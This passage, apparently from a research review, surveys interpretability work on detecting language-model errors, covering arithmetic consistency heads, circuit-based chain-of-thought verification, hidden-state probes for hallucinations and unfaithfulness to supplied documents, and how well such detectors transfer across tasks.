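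The researchers then traced which connections inside each model produced the verdict and found that fewer than 0.1% of the connections were enough to reproduce it. Some of the components involved were attention heads in the lower and middle layers that respond when the digits of the sum and the final answer match. These heads, which Bertolazzi and colleagues call *consistency heads*, compare the two numbers in the text without recalculating anything.

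If a model relies on these heads, it should miss an error that appears in both the equation and the final answer (5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples). All four models had great difficulty detecting such errors, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to 12%. Yet every model completed the equation 5 + 8 correctly every time.

Both can be true because the check takes place in the middle layers, while a probe can read the correct sum only in the upper layers. Attention in a given layer draws on the states of earlier tokens at that same depth. A sum the model computes in its upper layers at one token therefore can't reach a middle-layer head at a later token unless the model writes the sum down, and here the text already contains 16.

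Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this explanation by taking the hidden state from layer 22 at the first digit of the sum and adding it to layer 1 at the next digit. This raised Qwen-2.5-1.5B's accuracy on the repeated errors by about 81 percentage points. The result is strong evidence for the explanation, but only for small models, single-digit additions and solutions that the experimenters wrote.

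The consistency heads also make it harder to separate kinds of error. They detect an arithmetic mistake when two parts of a text disagree, and the same sort of comparison would detect a misquoted figure in a summary. If a model wrongly adds up Parna Optics' revenue to 92 million and then reports 92 million, this check would miss the mistake because the two figures match.

### Faulty steps in the graph of a computation

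For longer problems, models usually write out their working, called a chain of thought, and any step in it can fail. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, looked for faulty steps in the way Llama-3.1-8B computed them. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), has four stages:

1. Replace each MLP with a transcoder, a network that learns to give the same output from the same input using only a few active features.
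2. For each step of the solution, build a graph that runs from the input tokens through the active features to the model's next-token scores. The weight of each connection measures how much one node influenced another.
3. Keep the parts of the graph that account for most of the influence (80%, for example) and summarise them in a fixed list of numbers. These include how many features are active in each layer, how strongly they are active, how densely they connect and how certain the output is.
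4. Train a classifier on these numbers to separate right steps from wrong ones.

The researchers used two sets of artificial problems, in which the model evaluated either Boolean (true-or-false) or arithmetic expressions, and a program checked every step. They also used GSM8K, where a larger model labelled the steps and people reviewed many of the labels. These are the AUROCs:

| Detector | Boolean expressions | Arithmetic expressions | GSM8K |
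|---|---|---|---|
| CRV trained on Boolean expressions | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| CRV trained on arithmetic expressions | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| CRV trained on GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| CRV trained on all three | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Best method using only the model's output scores | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Linear probe on the step's average hidden state | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

CRV beat every other method on the task it was trained on but did much worse on the other tasks. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different reasoning tasks leave different patterns in the computation.

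Judging by the table, however, some of what CRV learned probably concerns the format of the problem rather than the kind of reasoning that failed. CRV barely transferred between arithmetic expressions and GSM8K problems (0.55 and 0.57), although both consist largely of small calculations. It did better from Boolean to arithmetic expressions (0.70), which involve different operations but are written in a similar format.

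Training one classifier on all three tasks recovered most of the lost performance, so a single classifier can learn several patterns. The exception was Boolean expressions, where this classifier scored 0.65 and one trained only on that task scored 0.76. That comparison is less reliable because only 0.2% of the Boolean steps were wrong.

Even on arithmetic, where it did best, CRV would be hard to use for detecting errors because it also flags many correct steps. When set to catch 95% of wrong steps, it flagged 37% of correct ones on arithmetic and about 80% on the other two tasks. Many wrong steps look like correct ones internally. When the researchers plotted the steps by their graph measurements, the wrong ones formed a dense group inside the region that correct steps occupied. Removing the measurements of the graph's shape lowered AUROC on arithmetic only from 0.92 to 0.91, while removing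 the measurements of individual features lowered it to 0.88.

The researchers used the graph to help repair an error Llama-3.1-8B made in evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). The model correctly found that 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied 7 by 14 instead of adding 7. When the researchers set a strongly active feature associated with multiplication to zero, the model reached the right answer, 147. They repaired a second error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These repairs identify a component behind each mistake, but two cases can't show that the classifier's patterns cause errors in general.

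In the first case, the wrong step was 7 × 14 = 98. The model used the wrong operation but calculated the product correctly, so a detector that compares its product with the true product would miss the error. This may partly explain why the linear probe performed close to guessing here, while *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* got good results from hidden states. That study also read the state at the equals sign, whereas Zhao and colleagues averaged over the whole step. Averaging can't be the full explanation, because they also tried the last token and got slightly worse results.

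### How hidden states move through a solution

In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) followed hidden states across whole solutions to GSM8K problems. They had Llama-3.1-8B number its steps, recorded the hidden state just before each step label and just before the final answer, and measured how far it moved from each point to the next.

Right and wrong solutions started out alike. The average distance from the first recorded state to the second was 170.1 in right solutions and 169.8 in wrong ones. The distance from the final step to the answer was longer in right solutions (115.0) than in wrong ones (101.6).

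Whether the final answer would be right was also easier to predict from the last steps than from the first. A classifier that used only the first steps had an average AUROC of about 0.63. It averaged 0.83 across layers when it used the last steps, and reached 0.87 in the best layer. Predictions from the number of steps alone scored 0.65, and predictions from measures of the model's certainty about its next token scored 0.77, so the classifier was detecting more than length or confidence.

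The classifier transferred poorly, with its AUROC falling from 0.87 on GSM8K to 0.73 on MATH-500 (competition problems) and 0.64 on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects). The lowest score, 0.60, came from GSM8K itself, when Sun and colleagues stopped telling the model how to lay out its steps. They attribute the drops on the other datasets to differences in the errors that each task produces, but this can hardly explain the drop within GSM8K, where the model and the questions were the same. Probes for which step the model had reached remained at least 83% accurate without the layout instructions.

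Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, ran a probe at every token of the longer chains that seven reasoning models produced. A second classifier then predicted whether the answer would be wrong from features of the resulting curve of scores, such as its trend and how much it fluctuated. They compared this method with using a single probe score for the whole chain.

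The curve helped a little within MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 comes, raising AUROC by an average of 6.3 points when the researchers trained on six categories of problem and tested on the seventh. It gave no gain between GSM8K and MATH for the five Qwen and Llama models. The two Gemma models gained 24 and 57 points on GSM8K, but their single-score probes had been the weakest there, and one had scored only 0.31, the lowest in the study. Part of the 57-point gain may therefore come from the second classifier learning to reverse that probe's ranking.

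The two studies' results differ on timing. Sun and colleagues found that the early steps contain little information about the answer, while Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that their predictions were almost as good after the first 5% of the chain as at the end. The studies used different models and measurements, and the second also used the hidden states of the question. A signal that is nearly complete so early can't come from a mistake that the model makes halfway through. Unless most chains go wrong at the start, the signal probably reflects something else, such as how hard the question is.

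*Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) describes a classifier that follows each token's hidden state from layer to layer. After training on a single dataset, it beat linear probes on other tasks. But it predicts whether the reasoning in a text shown to the model is valid, so the result may not carry over to errors in the model's own reasoning.

Transfer may be difficult partly because a chain of thought mixes several activities. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search for Truth from Reasoning*, trained linear probes to predict from an unfinished chain whether it would end in the right answer. The probes were about 55% accurate at arbitrary tokens and 69% at the ends of sentences. Grouping the sentences by the similarity of their hidden states and training a separate probe for each group raised accuracy to about 78%.

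Wang and colleagues interpret the groups as patterns of reasoning, such as making a plan or retrieving a fact, each with its own correctness direction. Fitting several probes instead of one could raise accuracy by itself, so this interpretation needs a test with labelled activities. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026), which measured how much hidden states change when a model reasons at length, offers some support for the interpretation. The effect was strongest on mainly computational problems and seemed weaker where the model also had to retrieve a lot of knowledge.

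### What a failed chain still contains

A chain of reasoning that ends in a wrong answer can still contain useful information. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) had models solve GSM8K problems with and without written working. Llama-3.1-8B solved 84.6% of the problems with written working and 8.7% without it. The researchers then copied individual hidden states from the written solution into the run without working and let the model continue from there.

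For 99.5% of the problems, at least one copied state led to the right answer, including all but six of the roughly 200 problems that the model had got wrong when it wrote out its working. The number of attempts weakens this evidence. The researchers tried every token at half of the layers, or about 1,600 attempts for a chain of 100 tokens. When they replaced the successful states with random vectors of the same length, 21% of the attempts still succeeded.

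The share of successful attempts is more informative. When one right chain and one wrong chain were picked at random, the share was higher in the right one 82% of the time. Successes were also more common for states from early in the chain, and for verbs and names (42% and 36%) than for the numbers going into a calculation (13%). When the copied state came from a verb or a name, the model often wrote out a fresh solution. The state had probably passed on an understanding of the problem, which the model then solved again. The study's title therefore overstates the results, which don't show that the failed chain contained a finished solution.

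*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* extends this approach to 25 reasoning tasks. The researchers trained probes to separate states that recover the right answer from states that do not. A probe from one task scored above chance on another in 587 of 600 pairs, so the tasks have something in common. Transfer was weaker between arithmetic and the other kinds of task. For Llama-3.1-8B, average AUROC was 0.62–0.75 among logical, temporal, spatial, causal and linguistic tasks, but only 0.55–0.63 between arithmetic and any of these. The researchers suggest that arithmetic is harder and needs more steps of computation. The results do not directly contradict those of Zhao and colleagues, because these probes predict whether a state is useful rather than whether a step is wrong.

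### What the errors inside a chain are made of

A language model can get a mathematics problem wrong because of a step that is not mathematical. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasoning of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 2,500 problems. When an answer was wrong, a much larger model located the faulty step and labelled it as either a conflict with the context or a factual error. The larger model also rewrote each factual error as a separate question, which the researchers put to the small model without the surrounding reasoning. If the small model now answered correctly, they concluded that it could recall the fact and that the surrounding reasoning had caused the error.

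They repeated the exercise with a second judge. As shares of all wrong answers, the results were:

| Faulty step | Judge: Qwen3-235B | Judge: GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| A fact the model gets right in isolation | 68% | 59% |
| A conflict with the context | 21% | 29% |
| A fact the model also gets wrong in isolation | 11% | 12% |

Many of the errors in the largest group, the 68%, may be arithmetic slips or misapplied formulas. The judge had only two labels to choose from, so it had to put calculation errors under one of them. "What is 18 + 23 + 27 + 34?" can be asked as a separate question, and a model that answers it correctly would count as knowing the fact. The count does show that the model could usually do in isolation what it failed to do in the chain. In that respect, these errors resemble the ones Simhi and colleagues found, where a model errs despite knowing the answer, although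 a single correct reply is a weaker test of knowledge than theirs.

Two other experiments by Hu and colleagues support the idea that context causes many of these errors. When they added irrelevant conditions to GSM8K problems, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 90% to 75%. They also trained the model with larger rewards for steps that agreed with its other attempts at the same problem. After this training, errors on facts it had learned fell from 22.8% to 16.9% of all answers, while conflicts with the context stayed about the same (7.1% and 7.7%). The two kinds of error may therefore need different remedies.

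This makes "reasoning error" a less clearly defined category than recall errors or departures from a text. Suppose a model has to work out how many years before 2025 Estonia adopted the euro. It recalls 2009, subtracts correctly and answers 16. Classified by its first faulty step, this is a recall error, though it looks like a reasoning error. If the model instead writes the correct year, 2011, but subtracts 2001 on the next line, it has departed from a text that it wrote itself.

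It may be more useful to ask what the model was doing when it went wrong. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) divided chains of thought into eight operations, including recalling a rule, extracting information from the problem, deduction and arithmetic. Probes on the hidden states of Qwen3-8B identified the operation with an average AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.85 for a classifier given only the words. GPT-5 supplied the labels, which matched the majority of human annotators on 64 of 84 examples, so the categories are somewhat rough.

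Jeong and colleagues could still recognise the operations when the model carried them out wrongly. In chains that ended in a wrong answer, average AUROC was 0.955 for faulty steps and 0.971 for sound steps of the same kind. The drop was clearest for deduction and arithmetic. There was little difference for recall, which fits the evidence that misremembering a fact often looks much like remembering one.

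Recall, extraction and arithmetic are distinct activities inside the model, but a wrong answer to a word problem can come from any of them. An experiment that trains a probe on trivia questions and tests it on word problems therefore compares recall errors with a mixture of errors, which may also include recall errors. To compare recall errors with reasoning errors properly, researchers would need to label the faulty step, not just the final answer.

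## What happens inside a model when it departs from the text it was given?

When a prompt contains a document, a language model can draw its answer from the document or from facts stored in its weights. Attention can copy words from the document to the point where the model is writing, and the MLPs can add stored facts there. If the two sources disagree, the answer depends on which contributes more. This conflict causes some of the answers that depart from the document, but others occur when the model has no stored fact that could conflict with it.

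### A switch between document and memory

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) studied the competition between a given text and the model's own knowledge. One of their prompts, for example, states that "The capital of France is London" and then asks what the capital of France is. An added instruction told the model either to follow the context or to ignore it, so the right answer was London in the first case and Paris in the second. They trained the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B on such prompts, and counted a question as solved only if the model answered correctly under both instructions.

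To find where a model chooses which source to answer from, researchers ran it on two prompts that differed only in the instruction and copied attention outputs at the last token from one run into the other. Copying the outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer. Yet the answer from the context had a low probability in the model's intermediate states until after layer 24. The middle layers seem to encode which source to use, and later layers seem to fetch the answer from it.

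A single direction u in the hidden state h after layer 16 is enough to control the choice. Minder and colleagues replaced the part of h that lies along u with a fixed amount c:

new h = h − (u·h)u + c·u, where |u| = 1

Setting c to 6 makes the model answer London, and setting it to −6 makes it answer Paris. With this intervention and no instruction in the prompt, the model answered 83% of the questions correctly, compared with 95% with written instructions. The same direction also worked in the chat model without the extra training (73%), so the training probably did not create it. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

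This direction alone cannot identify errors, because answering from memory is right if the user asked for outside knowledge but wrong if they asked what the document contains. A detector would have to compare the source the model is using with the one the user wanted. The models were better at following a context that contained the answer itself than one that changed only a step towards it, such as stating that 5 + 1 = 8 in a question about (5 + 1)/2.

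### Scores for copying and for stored knowledge

Other researchers have tried to detect unfaithful answers by measuring how much each source contributes. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, use only attention. For each attention head and each token the model writes, they compute

lookback ratio = A(context) / (A(context) + A(new))

where A(context) is the average attention per token of the prompt and A(new) is the average per token that the model has written so far. Suppose a 40-token prompt includes the false statement about London, and the model has written five tokens, "The capital of France is". (The numbers in this example are invented.) A head that spends 80% of its attention on the prompt gives each prompt token 0.02 and each new token 0.04, so its ratio is 0.02/0.06, or 0.33. A head that spends only 40% on the prompt has averages of 0.01 and 0.12 and a ratio of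 0.08. A linear classifier takes the ratios of all 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7B, averaged over a passage, and predicts whether the prompt supports the passage.

The ratio also depends on length. With a 400-token prompt, the head that spends 80% of its attention on the prompt would score only 0.05, less than the inattentive head in the example. At the first token of an answer, there is no new text to attend to, so *LEMON* (2026), which describes the same features, sets A(new) to zero. This makes the ratio 1 for every head. A classifier can therefore respond to the length of the document or the position in the answer as well as to neglect of the source.

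In tests on Llama-2-7B, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.91 for question answering and 0.89 for news summaries when it received passages with known boundaries. When trained on one task and tested on the other, it scored 0.82–0.85, about the same as a probe on hidden states. On windows of eight tokens, which are closer to what a monitor would see as a model writes, the hidden-state probe did better on the task it was trained on (0.95–0.97 against the classifier's 0.85–0.87) but worse on the other task (0.58–0.59 against 0.66).

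In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) also measure stored knowledge. They compute an external context score for each attention head. They average the final-layer hidden states of the 10% of document tokens that the head attends to most, then take the cosine similarity between this average and the final-layer state at the position where the model is writing. Their parametric knowledge score for each MLP is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the vocabulary probabilities computed from the hidden states before and after the MLP. Cheang and colleagues used the same measure for recall errors.

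Suppose the state before an MLP gives London a probability of 0.8 and Paris 0.2, and the state after it gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The parametric knowledge score is then 0.13. If the MLP had changed the probabilities only to 0.75 and 0.25, the score would have been 0.002. The full detector adds up the scores of selected components:

H = α × (sum of MLP scores) − β × (sum of head scores)

Suppose α = β = 1, with one MLP and one head. If the head's score is 0.2 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, the results are 0.13 − 0.2 = −0.07 and 0.002 − 0.6 ≈ −0.60. The first case is more suspicious because its value is higher.

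Sun, Zang and colleagues examined Llama-2-7B on RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which people marked every passage that the source does not support. For 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads, the average context score was higher in faithful responses than in unfaithful ones. MLPs in the later layers had higher average knowledge scores in unfaithful responses. Heads sometimes failed to attend to the relevant part of the document, but more often they attended to it and the model then lost the information.

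The researchers then added noise to the attention of the copying heads and amplified the MLPs they had identified. Both changes affected the probability of faithful responses more than the same changes to other components did. So these components matter for faithful writing, but the test doesn't show that they caused any particular error.

The detector reached an AUROC of 0.73–0.75 on RAGTruth responses by Llama-2-7B and 0.82 on those by Llama-2-13B, only slightly better than probes on the same models' hidden states (0.70–0.72 and 0.80–0.81). The context score may also work partly for a simpler reason than the proposed mechanism. It compares the new token with words in the source, so it tends to be high whenever the answer resembles the source.

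### Unfaithful answers with nothing to compete

To rule out answers from stored knowledge, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026), in *RAGognizer*, asked four models about facts from Wikipedia with references dated after 23 May 2024, which the models could not have learned in training. Half the prompts contained the passage that answers the question. The rest contained only similar passages, so the right response to those prompts was to decline.

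Llama-2-7B still produced unsupported content in 57% of its responses, on both answerable and unanswerable questions. The MLPs may have supplied plausible guesses in these cases, so the result does not contradict *ReDeEP*. But competition between two definite answers, such as London and Paris, cannot explain all context-unfaithful errors.

Ridder and colleagues also attached a small classifier to the model's middle layer and trained the two together, so that the model learned both to write answers and to represent unsupported tokens differently from supported ones. The AUROC for telling the two kinds of token apart rose from 0.79 to 0.90, and the share of responses with unsupported content fell to 13%. Ordinary training on good answers did not make the tokens easier to tell apart.

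### Detecting the error from another model's hidden states

All of these methods examine the model that wrote the answer. Another approach gives the document and the finished answer to a second model, the observer, and probes the observer's hidden states. O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Single Direction of Truth*, using Gemma-2 models and a linear probe at the final full stop. They took news articles and had GPT-4.1 write either a sentence the article supported or one with a made-up detail.

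The probe's scores are F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are errors with the share of errors that the probe flags. If half the cases are errors, flagging every case would score 0.67. The probe scored 0.97–0.99 on news, and its score dropped little when trained on one news collection and tested on another. On short stories that end in a logical contradiction, such as a bald man going for a haircut, it scored only 0.75 with the 9-billion-weight model and 0.84 with the 27-billion-weight one.

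The direction O'Neill and colleagues found may partly represent whether text is new or repeated. When they added it to the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B as that model wrote summaries, 86% of the summaries contained unsupported content. When they subtracted it, 35% did, but 84% were now repetitive. In ordinary text, the probe also gave its lowest scores to repeated phrases. In the news data, a sentence with a made-up detail contains something new by design, which would help a probe that detects new text.

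Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Grounding Probes*, using real errors from RAGTruth. An observer model reads the passages, the question and the response in one pass, without generating text. They average its middle-layer hidden states over the response tokens, reduce the result to 512 numbers and fit a linear classifier to 15,090 labelled responses. On 2,700 test responses from six generators, AUROC was 0.88 with a 3-billion-parameter observer and 0.89 with a 14-billion-parameter one.

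Some of that score comes from mixing generators whose error rates range from 9% to 56%, because a probe can score higher by detecting the style of an unreliable generator. For the largest observer, the average score within each generator was 0.86. Leaving a generator out of the training data lowered the score by at most about 0.02, so the probe hardly depends on being trained on that generator's text. Response length explains little of the score, since AUROC was still 0.88 among responses of similar length.

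The same observers did much worse when Rathmayr and colleagues asked them whether any part of the response was unsupported. AUROC, calculated from the probability of "yes", ranged from 0.42 to 0.73. They used a single untuned prompt, so better wording might close some of the gap. Still, the hidden states contained a good deal of information that the models' answers to this prompt did not.

Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, took a similar approach with seven observers of 0.5 to 9 billion weights. Their detectors scored 0.81 to 0.84 on RAGTruth, and larger observers did little better than smaller ones. Of the eighteen kinds of feature they used, attention to the source was the most useful. O'Neill and colleagues, by contrast, traced their probe's signal to MLPs and found no consistent contribution from attention heads.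 Both findings could be right, since attention weights can correlate with an error even if the heads' outputs do not contribute to the direction that a particular probe uses.

Singh and colleagues also used word overlap and the score of a separate text-based detector as features, so their result does not test hidden states alone. On a collection held out of training, AUROC fell to 0.73–0.77. They attribute the drop to the length of the sources, which averaged about 3,000 characters in that collection, whereas training cut every source to 1,200. Six to nine of their signals, depending on the observer, also reversed direction.

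Hidden states are not essential to this kind of detection. Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIN*, compared probes on Qwen3-4B with models that read the same texts and give a verdict. These are the AUROCs on the three tasks in RAGTruth, with the grounding probes for comparison:

| Detector | Question answering | Summaries | Descriptions of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding probes, four observers | 0.858–0.870 | 0.770–0.838 | 0.861–0.880 |
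| Best *SIRIN* probe on Qwen3-4B | 0.880 | 0.828 | 0.853 |
| Qwen3-4B, asked for a verdict | 0.761 | 0.642 | 0.790 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to give a verdict | 0.935 | 0.918 | 0.934 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, asked for a verdict | 0.888 | 0.820 | 0.868 |

### Faithfulness as a relation between two texts

An observer can catch these errors because the given text and the model's output contain everything it needs. If a summary of the Parna Optics report says the company has 460 employees, any competent reader can compare that figure with the 640 in the report, even one who has never heard of the company. But if the prompt contains no document and the model gives a false date for Estonia's adoption of the euro, the reader would have to know the right date to catch the error.

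A generator processes each token of its answer after writing it, with the document still in the prompt. Its hidden states may therefore contain the result of the same comparison between answer and document that an observer would make. A probe on those states could detect this result without detecting what went wrong while the model was writing.

Access to the generator's own states gave no obvious advantage. Parchiev and colleagues had Qwen3-4B answer questions about Wikipedia passages, and their best probe of its states had an AUROC of 0.78. A copy of Qwen3-4B trained to judge the text alone scored 0.87. On RAGTruth responses by Llama-2-13B, the largest grounding probe scored 0.92, while *ReDeEP* and the probes on Llama-2-13B's own states scored 0.80–0.82. The second comparison is not quite fair, because the observer is a newer model and *ReDeEP* fits far fewer numbers to labelled data.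 Rathmayr and colleagues did not apply their own method to a generator's states, which would directly test whether the generator has any extra information.

The position of the signal also fits this account. The observer's hidden states were almost useless at the last token before the response (0.52), while averaging them over the response gave 0.73–0.80 in the same comparison. Before the response, the observer has not yet read the text in which a mismatch could appear. Even so, 0.52 is surprisingly low, because the prompt reveals which of the three tasks is involved, and their error rates range from 18% to 64%, so knowing the task should already help predict errors.

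An answer can be unfaithful to its source because it swaps one name for another, adds a detail or draws a false conclusion, and a linear probe may learn to detect only some of these errors. Rathmayr and colleagues tested their RAGTruth probes on HaluEval, a collection of artificial errors. AUROC was 0.84–0.94 for question answering, 0.68–0.80 for dialogue and 0.64–0.70 for summaries. RAGTruth contains summaries but no dialogue, so an unfamiliar task can't explain why scores were lowest for summaries.

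### When the supplied text is false

If a document gives London as the capital of France, the answer "London" is faithful to the document but untrue, and "Paris" is true but unfaithful. Models produce both kinds of answer. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) gave six models trivia questions together with documents in which another model had replaced the right answer with a wrong one. Llama-3-8B answered 71% of questions correctly without a document, 89% with the original document and 36% with the altered one. The other five models scored 30–41% with altered documents. Most of the correct answers given with altered documents presumably came from memory, and a good faithfulness detector ought to flag them.

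One might expect a truth probe to ignore a false document and follow what the model has stored. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested this on statements in the prompt, rather than on answers that the model had produced. In one set of prompts, the model sees a school science question, such as when New York has its shortest day. It then sees a premise, "New York is located in the northern hemisphere", which the prompt calls either correct or incorrect. Last comes a proposed answer, and the probe estimates the probability that this answer is right. These are the average estimates for Llama-2-7B from a linear probe that had seen no premises in training:

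| Premise | Answer that the premise supports (December) | Answer that the premise contradicts (June) |
|---|---|---|
| Called correct | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| Called incorrect | 0.59 | 0.41 |

The premises are true, so a prompt that calls one incorrect contradicts world knowledge. Calling the premise incorrect typically changed the probe's estimate by 1.36 times as much as adding the premise had. A probe that followed only world knowledge would have given the same estimates in both rows, so this one largely followed the prompt. It still favoured the true answer, perhaps because the model had stored that answer independently of the premise.

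Some of this movement is not sound inference. With the same probe, an unrelated premise shifted the estimate about 0.9 times as much as the relevant one. Schouten and colleagues also used descriptions of pictures that the model could not see. A probe trained with premises gave supported statements 0.90 after a premise called correct and 0.81 after one called incorrect. The probe may have responded too little to the word "incorrect". Their scoring instead treats such a small change as a sign that the model relies on its own judgment of the premise, but the model has little basis for judging a description of a picture it has never seen.

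Other results suggest that the model uses this direction when it draws conclusions. Moving the hidden states of a premise towards "false" in Llama-2-13B lowered the estimates for statements that follow from it by up to about ten percentage points. In OLMo-7B, the later layers of the instruction-tuned version depended more on what the prompt asserted than those of the base version did. A truth probe applied to an answer about a document will therefore measure a mixture of truth and faithfulness to it, and the mixture may change with the layer and the model's training.

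In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) tested whether models make more mistakes with data that contradict what they have stored. They gave nine models short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects and asked for sentences expressing them. Some lists were true, some had their names and dates swapped for others of the same type, and some described invented entities. Another model, Kimi K3, rated how faithful each text was to its list from 1 to 5.

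The average rating was 4.49 for true data and 4.44 for false data. Even this small difference may come from the judge, Kimi K3, whose ratings exceeded human ratings by 0.35 points on true data but by only 0.16 on false data. That 0.19-point gap is almost four times the difference between the averages. A second judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, gave ratings 0.18 points lower for false data, but it agreed much less well with the human ratings. Telling the models to treat the data as authoritative made almost no difference.

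This seems at odds with the trivia experiment, where about a third of the answers contradicted the altered document, but the tasks differ. Restating a list of facts is close to copying, which Minder and colleagues also found easier than reasoning from an altered fact. With a trivia question, it is unclear whether the user wants the document's answer or the true one. The trivia models had also stored many of the right answers, while few of the nine models could reliably tell true Czech and Slovak data from false.

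Stored knowledge also occasionally overrode the given data in the restating task. Kochelka and colleagues found that when the data dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the year it actually took place.

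## Does a detector trained on one kind of error catch the others?

A detector trained on one kind of error sometimes catches others. Probes trained on trivia usually work on other general knowledge questions and often on simple sums, but they mostly fail on word problems. It is much less clear whether they catch departures from a supplied text. The failures are hard to interpret, because probes can fail even when the kind of error stays the same and only the subject, the wording or the source of the answers changes.

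Most of the evidence comes from five studies. Three tested probes on answers the model itself had produced: Cencerrado and colleagues, Orgad and colleagues, and Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. The other two studied statement truth or something close to it. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used true and false sentences about cities and sums. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, used right and wrong answers from existing datasets.

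The last two columns of the table show a probe's AUROC on data like its training data and on the new data. Ranges cover several models or datasets.

| Study | Model | Trained on | Tested on | Point of reading | AUROC, same data | AUROC, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cencerrado and colleagues | Six models, 7–70 billion weights | Trivia | Three other sets of factual questions | End of question | 0.73–0.83 | 0.59–0.88 |
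| Cencerrado and colleagues | Same | Trivia | Simple sums | End of question | 0.73–0.83 | 0.78–0.86 |
| Cencerrado and colleagues | Same | Trivia | GSM8K word problems | End of question | 0.73–0.83 | 0.50–0.60 |
| Orgad and colleagues | Mistral-7b-instruct | Each of ten datasets | The other nine | Best token for the test data | 0.75–0.97 | Seldom better than a confidence score |
| Azizian and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B | Each of seven datasets | The other six | End of answer | High | Large drops, except within general knowledge |
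| Poulis and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | One-step sums | Statements about cities | End of statement | High | 0.96 |
| Poulis and colleagues | Same | Counting among two cities | Counting among five cities | End of statement | About 1.0 | 0.57 |
| Lee and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Each of three sets of supplied answers | The other two, after adaptation | End of supplied answer | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64–0.75 |
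| Lee and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Supplied answers to TruthfulQA | The model's own answers to TruthfulQA | End of answer | 0.94 | 0.48 |

The lowest score, 0.48, comes from a test in which the questions did not change, and the score of 0.57 comes from one in which the subject and sentence form stayed the same.

### From trivia to sums and word problems

Cencerrado and colleagues trained their probes on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, using the model's hidden state before it had written anything. They applied each probe unchanged to five other sets of questions. Three were factual: which country a city is in, when a well-known person was born, and which country won a particular Olympic gold medal. The other two were GSM8K and simple sums such as 5 plus 2.

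The probes worked well on cities (0.73–0.88) and less well on birth years (0.68–0.83) and medals (0.59–0.77). They scored 0.78–0.86 on sums, higher than on trivia itself in five of the six models. A detector trained only on recall can therefore predict some arithmetic errors.

The wording of the questions doesn't explain this result. Cencerrado and colleagues also trained a classifier on a numerical summary of each question's text, produced by a separate model. This classifier beat the probe on trivia in five of the six models but scored only 0.34–0.53 on sums. The models' stated confidence usually did worse than the probe, although Llama 3.3 70B's did better on sums (0.91 against 0.84).

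On GSM8K the probes scored 0.50–0.60, and adding more trivia to the training data did not help. The researchers suggest that factual correctness and arithmetic correctness may be separate directions in the model. The result on sums counts against this, since adding two numbers is arithmetic. The probes failed to transfer to word problems, and there are several more ordinary explanations for that.

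There may be little to detect at the end of a word problem. Probes trained and tested on GSM8K were only 65–67% accurate, whereas probes trained and tested on sums were 83–96% accurate. A probe trained on another dataset is unlikely to do better on GSM8K than one trained on GSM8K itself.

The choice of layer also matters. The researchers used the layer that worked best on trivia, which in Llama 3.3 70B was layer 76 of 80. At layer 32, a probe trained on the same trivia scored 0.63 on GSM8K instead of 0.50, and 0.98 on sums instead of 0.84. Picking the best layer for the test data inflates a probe's score, but even then probes on the six models reached only 0.55–0.68 on GSM8K.

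The models also solved only 11% to 44% of these problems. Llama-3.1-8B solved 13%. Mehrafarin and colleagues measured 9% for the same model without written working and 85% with it. The models in this test therefore probably answered without writing out the steps. A probe that fails under those conditions might still detect errors in a written solution.

### Probes that read the answer

Orgad and colleagues tested probes on every pairing of ten datasets. Besides trivia and mathematics, these cover film casts, the sentiment of film reviews, pronouns that only common sense can resolve, whether one sentence implies another, and questions that come with documents. For each test dataset, the researchers found the token and layer that worked best, then trained probes on the other datasets at the same token and layer, so that a poor choice of either was less likely to hide transfer.

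Most of the scores were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence of transfer because the scoring method did not allow scores below 0.5. The researchers recorded an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, for example, to credit a probe that had found a real signal with its sign reversed. Someone using the probe to monitor a new task would not know to reverse its ranking.

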